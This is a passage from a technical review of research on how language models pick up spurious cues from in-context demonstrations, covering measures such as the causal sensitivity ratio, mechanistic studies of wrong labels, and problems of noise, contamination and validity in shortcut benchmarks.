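It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Harutyunyan and colleagues included only one text task, an inference task with negation words as the cue. Both changes together raised worst-group accuracy from 84.1% to 87.7%, but shuffling alone raised it to 87.5%. The model needed only two examples to reach 85.3%, so it still relied mostly on its weights. The method also requires training data that record the cue's value in every example, which developers won't have for a cue they don't know about. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge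 that larger models might behave differently.

### The Causal Sensitivity Ratio

In-context learning also works with tables of numbers. TabPFN is a transformer that receives labelled rows and predicts the outcome for a new one without further training. Its developers trained it on artificial data generated from causal models. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) suggests that this training might reduce reliance on spurious correlations, but says detailed evaluation is still lacking.

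Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Entangled by Design*, tested this with simulated data. They illustrate the problem with a hospital that predicts recovery from measurements containing a true health signal, C, and an equipment artefact, S. The artefact does not affect recovery, but an unrecorded factor such as patient demographics influences both, so the artefact predicts recovery at that hospital.

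Their Causal Sensitivity Ratio (CSR) compares how much the two parts of the input influence the model:

CSR = average change in the prediction when S is swapped ÷ average change when C is swapped

The replacement values come from another hospital, and the CSR uses the absolute size of each change. If swapping the artefact changes the predicted recovery score by 6 points on average and swapping the health signal changes it by 2, the CSR is 3. If swapping the artefact never changes a model's predictions, its CSR is 0.

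For ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, they derived the value exactly. When both parts enter the input at the same scale, it is:

CSR = κ × (covariance of S with the outcome ÷ covariance of C with the outcome)

κ is the average size of a swap in S divided by the average size of a swap in C. In the experiments κ was about 1.516, so covariances of 0.7 and 0.3 give a predicted CSR of 1.516 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 3.54, and the measured value was 3.56. Vlontzos and colleagues treat a CSR above 1 as failure, but a model that gave both parts equal weight would score 1.516 in this set-up, because the artefact varies more between hospitals. Dividing the CSR by κ would make it easier to interpret.

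More examples did not help when the artefact was the stronger predictor. Going from 16 to 512 examples raised the linear model's CSR from 2.00 to 3.48. This is reasonable when all the examples come from one hospital, since none of them shows that the artefact will stop predicting recovery elsewhere. TabPFN had a higher CSR than the linear model in only 15 of 64 settings, mostly those with the strongest artefacts. With covariances of 0.7 and 0.3, its CSR was 5.78.

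To correct this, Vlontzos and colleagues paired each row in the prompt with a copy that had the same outcome but another hospital's artefact. TabPFN's CSR fell to 0.07 from a reported 5.78, or from 13.1 if calculated from the average changes they quote. Yet its prediction error at new hospitals rose slightly, from 3.49 to 3.54, while the linear model's error fell from 5.15 to 3.39. A model can stop using a cue without becoming more accurate, so the CSR cannot replace a test on new data.

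The ratio also requires inputs that let researchers change the cue and the real signal separately. If a single number combines both, the model's weight cancels out and every linear model gets the same CSR. Separating the two is often hard in text, as it is with edited reviews.

### Where wrong labels take effect

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked inside existing language models instead of training new ones. They gave 11 models up to 40 demonstrations from 14 text classification datasets. The labels were either all correct or all wrong, with every text of one class given the same wrong label.

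They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its activity at an earlier layer, as if processing had stopped there. This shows which answer the activity favours and at which layer the preference appears. It is stronger evidence than a probe provides because the lens uses the model's own output step to interpret the activity.

In GPT-J's early layers, accuracy was similar whether the prompt's labels were correct or wrong. On all but two datasets, the accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14, after which accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly gave the wrong label that the demonstrations had assigned to the query's class.

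Halawi and colleagues then used ablation, which tests whether a component matters to the result by disabling it and measuring what changes. They disabled different components of GPT-J after layer 16 by setting their outputs to zero. The table gives the model's average accuracy in percent for each case.

| Disabled after layer 16 | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4 | 65.5 |
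| Everything | 47.7 | 64.0 |
| Attention heads only | 47.6 | 64.5 |
| Feed-forward parts only | 38.0 | 65.8 |

Attention heads account for nearly all of the effect. Disabling all the late layers helped much less in GPT2-XL (2.7 points) and GPT-NeoX (0.9 points). Halawi and colleagues selected five GPT-J heads, about 1% of the total, that attended to the labels of earlier examples from the query's class. Disabling them reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels by 38.9% on average, but disabling five random heads barely helped.

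Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model represents the right answer internally but copies the wrong one. But consistently wrong labels also define a rule, and researchers who study flipped labels often count following such a rule as successful learning. Heads that copy the labels of similar examples should be equally useful for new labels. When "A" and "B" replaced "Positive" and "Negative", the early layers no longer gave better-than-chance answers. The early layers seem to reflect what the label words meant in training, while later layers add information from the demonstrations. Disabling the five heads might therefore impair a model's ability to learn arbitrary labels. The datasets with correct labels would not reveal this, because the usual meaning of the words already indicates the answer.

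### One wrong example among several correct ones

A model's behaviour is easier to call an error when most demonstrations support the right rule. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models prompts with four, six or eight demonstrations, one of which followed a different rule. One task was operator induction, a text version of the question-mark arithmetic in VL-ICL Bench. The demonstrations might be 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, followed by the query 6 ? 3. Three support addition and one supports subtraction, so the answer should be 9. In the other task, invented words stand for colours and objects, and one demonstration gives a word the wrong meaning.

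Without demonstrations, the models scored 32% to 42% on operators, close to the one in three expected from guessing, and at most 8% on invented words. They therefore had to learn both the correct rule and the wrong one from the prompt. A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58 points on operators. The size of the drop depended on the wrong example's position in the prompt, and accuracy fell even when the other seven demonstrations were correct.

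A careful learner would not make this mistake. If it expects 10% of answers to be wrong, three demonstrations of addition and one of subtraction favour addition by at least 81 to 1, provided that each demonstration fits only one operator. With seven of addition and one of subtraction, the odds are more than 500,000 to 1. These prompts are therefore a better test of faulty learning than ambiguous prompts.

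When the wrong example turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, the new answer used that example's operator in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. The task has three possible operators, so choosing at random between the two wrong ones would match the example about 50% of the time. Both rates are higher than that, so the models were mostly following the example rather than making random errors.

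Jiao and colleagues then trained probes to detect each operator from the models' internal activity. With one wrong example in the prompt, the probes detected both the correct and the wrong operator, most clearly from the early to the middle layers. The researchers conclude that the models represent two competing rules. The way the probes were trained weakens this evidence, because a prompt counted as a positive case for an operator even if only one of its four demonstrations used it. A successful probe may be detecting only that subtraction occurred somewhere in the prompt, which any model that reads its prompt would register, so it does not show that the model was considering subtraction as the answer.

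The logit lens provides better evidence on that point. In this test, the model had to name the operation. The correct and wrong operators both had almost no probability in the early layers and gained it only in the late ones. In the last layer shown, the correct operator had a probability of 0.532 with clean demonstrations, and the wrong one had zero. With one wrong example, the correct operator had 0.393 and the wrong one 0.221. The wrong rule had therefore gained support, although the correct rule still led on average.

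This measurement may not fully explain the wrong answers in the main experiment. Here the models named an operator immediately, whereas in the main experiment they reasoned step by step before answering, in up to 2,048 tokens, and could have gone wrong at any point.

### Heads that weaken the right answer

Jiao and colleagues looked for the causes in two kinds of attention head. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early to middle layers, attend heavily to one position and change their output sharply when the example there is wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, show the largest drop in support for the correct rule over the wrong one when a wrong example appears. The table gives the relative change in accuracy (%) on operator prompts with a wrong example after disabling eight heads of each kind.

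| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +4.9 | +8.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9 | +1.9 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1 | +4.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6 | +2.0 | −2.6 |

The largest relative gains were 11.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 10.3% for Qwen3-0.6B, the latter with five susceptible heads disabled. The claim that disabling a few heads improves performance by over 10% comes from these results. On an accuracy of 60%, a relative gain of 11.1% would be under 7 percentage points. Qwen3-4B never gained more than 2%, although its wrong answers followed the misleading example most consistently. The heads clearly matter in some models, but they explain only part of the failure.

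Some of the heads may also weaken right answers when no example is wrong. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found such heads in three small Pythia models that had to infer a numerical rule from four correct demonstrations. Disabling these "cancellers" raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. A gain from disabling a head therefore does not prove that the head was spreading the error from a wrong example. Jiao and colleagues' comparison with random heads does not settle this, because Wang's cancellers were not random either. Disabling the same heads on prompts with no wrong examples would settle it. Halawi and colleagues did include that comparison, and disabling their five heads made little difference when the labels were correct.

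Ablation can also miss components that matter. In one of Wang's models, disabling the heads that supported the right answer reduced its log-odds advantage by 0.25, and disabling the cancellers increased it by 0.29. Disabling both groups together changed almost nothing, so a researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that none of these heads mattered. The heads' roles also depend on the task. One group opposed the right answer on a numerical rule but supported it when the task was to give antonyms.

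Halawi and colleagues note that if a head's output is normally far from zero, setting it to zero puts the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Replacing the output with its average disturbs the network less. When Wang did this with the cancellers, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +7.4 points, so it no longer improved in every setting.

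### Internal evidence on unfamiliar inputs

The language models in these studies had at most 20 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. Larger models may process conflicting examples differently. The tasks were short classifications, sums and invented vocabularies. In ordinary prompts, it is often unclear which demonstration is wrong.

Internal activity can also be ambiguous in the same way as a prompt. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data mention no female doctors and no men who are not doctors. Researchers could not use such data to tell a neuron that responds to "doctor" from one that responds to "male", although only the first would show that the model infers gender from profession. They would have to test the neuron on sentences about men who are not doctors, which would serve as disambiguating queries.

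Even a well-tested interpretation may not hold on new kinds of text. Lee and colleagues cite a case where researchers used a model's activity on chat conversations to identify an internal feature for refusing requests. The feature did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

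## Comparing models and benchmarks: ability, noise, contamination and unplanned cues

The most disputed comparison in this field is between large and small models. Two studies, one by Tang and colleagues and one by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, conclude that larger models rely on shortcuts more, while Han and colleagues conclude from their A-not-B tests that larger models resist them better. The survey by Song and colleagues cites all three studies as evidence that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, although Han and colleagues report the opposite.

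### Models with nothing to lose

In Tang and colleagues' tests, the planted word lowered accuracy on three review datasets by an average of 33.71 points for GPT-2 large but only 1.04 points for GPT-2 base. However, GPT-2 base scored 50.21% on SST2 without any cue, which is about chance. Its small drop is a floor effect rather than a sign of robustness, because a model that can't tell a positive review from a negative one has no skill for a cue to disrupt.

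The choice of measure matters a great deal for such a model. The table applies three measures to Tang and colleagues' figures, averaged over the three review datasets. The relative drop is the drop divided by accuracy without the cue. With two labels, the cue-following rate is 100% minus accuracy with the cue.

| Model | Accuracy, no cue (%) | Word: drop (points) | Word: relative drop | Word: cue-following | Sentence: drop (points) | Sentence: relative drop | Sentence: cue-following |
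|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 51.1 | 1.0 | 2% | 50% | 18.3 | 36% | 67% |
| GPT-2 large | 62.3 | 33.7 | 54% | 71% | 50.2 | 81% | 88% |
| OPT-1.3B | 87.8 | 9.9 | 11% | 22% | 29.7 | 34% | 42% |
| OPT-2.7B | 85.3 | 6.1 | 7% | 21% | 34.4 | 40% | 49% |
| OPT-6.7B | 90.0 | 8.8 | 10% | 19% | 31.0 | 34% | 41% |
| OPT-13B | 93.3 | 20.2 | 22% | 27% | 33.2 | 36% | 40% |

GPT-2 base was guessing both with and without the word cue, so neither its performance drop nor its cue-following rate shows how robust it is. The drop makes it look like the most robust model, while the cue-following rate makes it look like one of the least robust.

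The claim that larger models are lazier rests mainly on OPT-13B's results with the planted word. Among the four OPT models, all of which could do the task, OPT-13B relied on that word more than the three smaller models did on every measure. With the sentence cue, the drops show no consistent trend with size, and OPT-13B has the lowest cue-following rate of the four. GPT-2 large, which is smaller than any of the OPT models, relied on both cues most.

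### Shortcut Suite and A-not-B on size

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues base their claim on Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and say it holds both with and without demonstrations. The next table gives the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on entailment pairs minus accuracy on non-entailment pairs, in points and averaged over the three HANS shortcuts.

| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
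| No demonstrations | 32.8 | 81.9 | 25.6 |
| Three demonstrations | 2.6 | 68.1 | 97.0 |
| Written reasoning, no demonstrations | 25.0 | −2.3 | 25.4 |
| Written reasoning, three demonstrations | 32.7 | 25.4 | 22.2 |

The gap grows steadily with model size in only one row. Without demonstrations, the largest model has the smallest gap, and with both reasoning and demonstrations, the gap shrinks as size increases, which is the opposite of the claim. Even the row that supports the claim is hard to interpret, because the 7B model got only 40.2% of ordinary pairs right, and guessing would give 33.3%. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues also report that the gap grows with size in Llama 3 models. GPT-4 doesn't fit this pattern, although OpenAI has not disclosed its size. It got 71% to 99% of the non-entailment pairs right with three demonstrations.

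The guessing floor also affects results on the negation, position and style sets. With three demonstrations, these changes lower accuracy by an average of 1.9 points for the 7B model, 6.6 for the 13B model and 7.9 for the 70B model. As a share of each model's accuracy above guessing, the losses are 27%, 26% and 32%, so most of the apparent difference between the models disappears.

Han and colleagues report that, with 25 demonstrations, accuracy fell by a relative average of 8.7% for their two larger models and 20.8% for the two smaller ones. In percentage points, the average drops were 4.5 and 11, so the larger models lost less by either measure. This pattern held for Llama 3, where the 8B model lost 22 points on average and the 70B model lost 3.5, but it reversed for Qwen1.5, where the 7B model lost nothing and the 72B model lost 5.5. Qwen1.5 7B's preference for the letter B protected it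 from a drop. In arithmetic with letters other than A and B, it lost 34% to 41% of its accuracy, close to the 44% that the 72B model lost with A and B.

Training probably matters more than size for resisting the pattern. Han and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B was worse at resisting it than Llama 3 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters but was trained on more and newer data. None of these comparisons varied size alone.

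Prompts can also hide a large model's abilities. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems. It attributes this partly to giving every model the same prompt, when large and small models respond to prompts differently. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a smaller vision-language model had beaten a larger one. When both models reasoned step by step, the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 cases and fell behind in 101. Some of that change would have happened on any rerun, because the cases were chosen for the smaller model's initial win.

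### Formats, orders and labels that move the score

Two models may also score differently because of prompt details that nobody meant to test. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and changed only capitalization, spacing, separators and numbering style. Across ten random formats, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points. For LLaMA 2 13B, the gap reached 76 points on one task.

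The format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA 2 13B or LLaMA 2 70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 queries. A significance test shows that a result would probably hold for new queries, but not that it would hold for a new format.

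The order of the demonstrations has a similar effect. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that reordering the same examples could reduce a model's accuracy from near the best of the time to chance, and that a good order for one model did not carry over to another. According to Song and colleagues, *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that models tend to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, and they also favour the most frequent label. If the last few demonstrations in a planted-cue test all have the target label, this tendency will add to the apparent effect of the cue. Researchers can avoid this by shuffling the demonstrations for each prompt and balancing the labels.

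Newer models' scores depend less on the choice and order of demonstrations, but they still vary. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each, with 500 test questions. Averaged over models from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, the standard deviation was 1.97 points between orders and 2.25 points between sets. GPT-5 nano varied about as much as the average, with 2.34 points between orders and 1.98 between sets.

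### How many queries and prompts a 5-point difference needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level. If they use separate queries for the two, each needs:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For accuracies of 60% and 55%, that comes to 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 queries each. For 90% and 85%, it is about 680 each. Fewer are needed if both accuracies are measured on the same queries. If 15% of the answers then change from right to wrong or the reverse, about 460 queries are enough.

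The two standard deviations in *Order Matters* imply that accuracy has a standard deviation of at most about 3 points across prompts with randomly chosen and ordered demonstrations. If that standard deviation is 3 points and each model gets one such prompt, two equally accurate models will differ by 5 points or more almost one time in four, however many queries the researchers use. To detect a real 5-point difference, they need about seven prompts for each model.

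Settling the dispute over size requires more than this because it means comparing two drops, each of which is a difference between two accuracies. If each condition uses separate queries and prompts, detecting a 5-point difference between drops takes roughly 3,000 queries and 12 prompts per condition. Reusing the same prompts and queries with and without the cue should reduce both numbers. But each calculation ignores the other source of noise, and a cue's effect may vary more between prompts than ordinary accuracy does. Few studies report how much it varies.

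Published tests often fall short of these numbers. Han and colleagues used at most 100 questions per task, and Si and colleagues used 1,200 queries but only three sets of demonstrations. This kind of noise is too small to explain the large effects in this field, such as drops of 30 or 40 points, but it can change the ranking of models that differ by a few points. The problem extends well beyond shortcut benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

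### Contamination

Most shortcut benchmarks reuse public datasets such as SST-2, MNLI and SQuAD. A model may have been trained on the test items and their answers, so a correct answer can come from memory. There is good evidence that this matters in mathematics. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which models did better on public benchmarks than on equivalent unpublished questions, and the difference was greater for models that were more likely to generate the benchmark's own examples.

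On a shortcut benchmark, contamination can make a model look more robust than it is. If a model follows the cue on half of all unfamiliar queries but remembers the answers to 30% of the test set, its cue-following rate will be 0.7 × 50% = 35% instead of 50%. Adding a sentence to the end of a well-known review may do little to prevent this, because the model can still recognise the rest of the review. Han and colleagues suspect something similar in their science questions, on which accuracy was close to 100% and the misleading pattern had little effect, but the questions may simply have been easy.

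Memorization can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. *On the Limits of Scale* notes that larger models may have seen more benchmark data. If so, a large model could rely on a cue more than a small one does and still show a smaller drop in accuracy. Tests with new label words are less affected by memorization, because a model that remembers a review is positive still has to learn from the prompt whether "foo" means positive. Kossen and colleagues' private messages are better still, because neither the texts nor the answers were public.

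Bean and colleagues recommend checking for contamination when a benchmark is built, keeping some items secret and generating new items by a procedure. Each remedy has a cost:

- Secret items lose their protection once developers have seen them, and outsiders can't check them for wrong labels or unintended cues.
- Newly written items may differ from the old ones in difficulty or style, so a lower score on them need not mean that the model had memorised the old ones.
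- Generated items usually follow templates, and templates are regular enough to become cues themselves. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* reports dramatic gains from fine-tuning on such items and points out that a related study did not check whether its own gains came from reasoning or shortcuts.

A more informative design would run the same test on old and new items, with and without the cue. If the cue lowers scores much more on the new items, the model was probably relying on memory to answer the old ones. Comparing the two drops also cancels some of the difference in difficulty between the old and new items.

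### Looking for cues nobody planted

Song and colleagues observe that most studies of in-context learning assume the shortcut is already known. The easiest way to find an unknown shortcut is to read a model's errors, which is how Mueller and colleagues found the unplanned rule about negated auxiliaries.

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, automates the search for fine-tuned classifiers. It works in four steps:

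1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for instance whether the second sentence contains "never".
2. A statistical test looks for patterns that go with one label and repeats the check on separate data.
3. The program examines texts that have the pattern but a different correct label. It keeps the pattern if the classifier gives the associated label more often there than on texts without the pattern.
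4. A language model edits the pattern out of individual texts while preserving the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the pattern counts as a shortcut.

On MNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical test, including word overlap and negation. The edits showed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither classifier relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of its label by about ten. A strong association in a dataset therefore doesn't show that a model uses it, and two models with the same training data can use different cues.

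In a manual check, 94 of 100 edits preserved the correct label. When patterns occur together, an edit removes them in a single step, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one. A greater limitation is that every cue must fit into a line of code. This allows length, punctuation and shared words but excludes topic and writing style, which in-context learning studies have found that models use.

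*UNMASK* has not been tried on prompted models, and only part of it would carry over easily. Researchers can edit a query and compare the model's answers whether or not the model was fine-tuned, but the statistical step would not work on a single prompt. If a cue appears in six of eight positive demonstrations and two of eight negative ones, Fisher's exact test, which *UNMASK* uses, gives p = 0.13, so the cue would not be statistically significant even before any correction for testing many patterns. Yet Tang and colleagues found that a cue in one of eight demonstrations could mislead a model.

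One solution is to search the demonstrations' source dataset for associations, then use edits to test the most promising cues in prompts. Repeating the edits after balanced demonstrations would distinguish shortcuts acquired in context from those imported from pretraining. Pretraining data is usually inaccessible, so candidates for imported shortcuts have to come from guesses or from the model's errors.

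### Whether the benchmarks agree

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the property it is supposed to measure. One sign is convergent validity, meaning that tests of the same property should rank models in roughly the same order. Another is discriminant validity, meaning that a test should not simply track a different property, such as general ability.

Tests of spurious correlations often fail the first requirement. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared 22 methods for making trained classifiers more robust. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset. They argue that agreement should be expected only between benchmarks that are difficult for the same reason, and measure this with:

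K = log (likelihood of the worst group's labels under a model trained to avoid the cue ÷ their likelihood under an ordinary model)

A high K means that the cue causes much of the difficulty. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.15 for MultiNLI with negation as the cue, so training against the cue gave no benefit on MultiNLI. MultiNLI also agreed no better with benchmarks of similar K than with others. These results are about training methods, and MultiNLI could still be useful for testing prompts.

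Shortcut Suite allows a similar check for in-context learning, because Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested the same eight models on all six cues. The table ranks the models by points lost on each modified set with three demonstrations, then compares each ranking with the models' rankings by accuracy on ordinary pairs and by average HANS gap. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

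| Ranking by points lost to | Correlation with ordinary accuracy | Correlation with HANS gap |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.93 | −0.38 |
| Position | 0.90 | −0.21 |
| Style | 0.86 | −0.19 |

The three losses also correlate with one another at 0.81 to 0.86. This is weak evidence of convergent validity, because all three nearly reproduce the ranking by ordinary accuracy. The better a model was at the task, the more it lost, which is the floor effect again. All three correlate negatively with the HANS gap. With only eight models, this could be chance, and leaving out ChatGLM3-6B, which seems to give almost every pair the same answer, brings the correlation for negation to −0.07. Still, the results show no sign of a single trait of "shortcut reliance" behind all six cues.

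*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found the same kind of problem in general benchmarks. Standard statistical methods extracted one dominant factor from a large set of leaderboard results, which appeared to stand in for model size. Kearns's alternative lets size influence abilities and abilities influence scores, and it allows for measurement error. It predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately. Shortcut researchers could similarly compare only models of equal accuracy on ordinary queries, or include that accuracy in the analysis.

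### Whether they predict failures in use

A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict how models behave in real use. There is little evidence on whether benchmarks for shortcuts in prompts do this. Only 31.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their results with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The closest evidence comes from Štefánik and colleagues' fine-tuned models. The models' reliance on known shortcuts closely matched their ranking on one new dataset but barely matched it on another.

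A direct test would start with prompts people have actually written. Researchers would search them for cues, collect new queries on which those cues fail, and check whether the models with the worst benchmark scores also make the most errors on these queries.

Such a study would also need current models, and many of the published results are for old ones.

| Test | Study | Most recent models tested |
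|---|---|---|
| Planted words and sentences | Tang and colleagues | GPT-2, OPT |
| Ambiguous demonstrations | Si and colleagues | GPT-3 (Davinci and text-davinci-002) |
| Sentence constructions and edited copies | Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Shortcut Suite | Yuan, Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 3 |
| A-not-B | Han and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen1.5 |
| Words in code | Fang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 |
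| Altered images | Wang, Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL |
| False rules in demonstrations | Li, Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash |

None of these results covers the leading models of late 2026. The older results may overstate or understate newer models' reliance on shortcuts, and newer models may also fail in ways that the older tests do not measure, such as picking up a shortcut through their own reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked reasoning models to predict grades from data that included misleading features. Without demonstrations, the Claude models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, apparently because they focused increasingly on the wrong features. A few demonstrations made every model more accurate, however long it reasoned.
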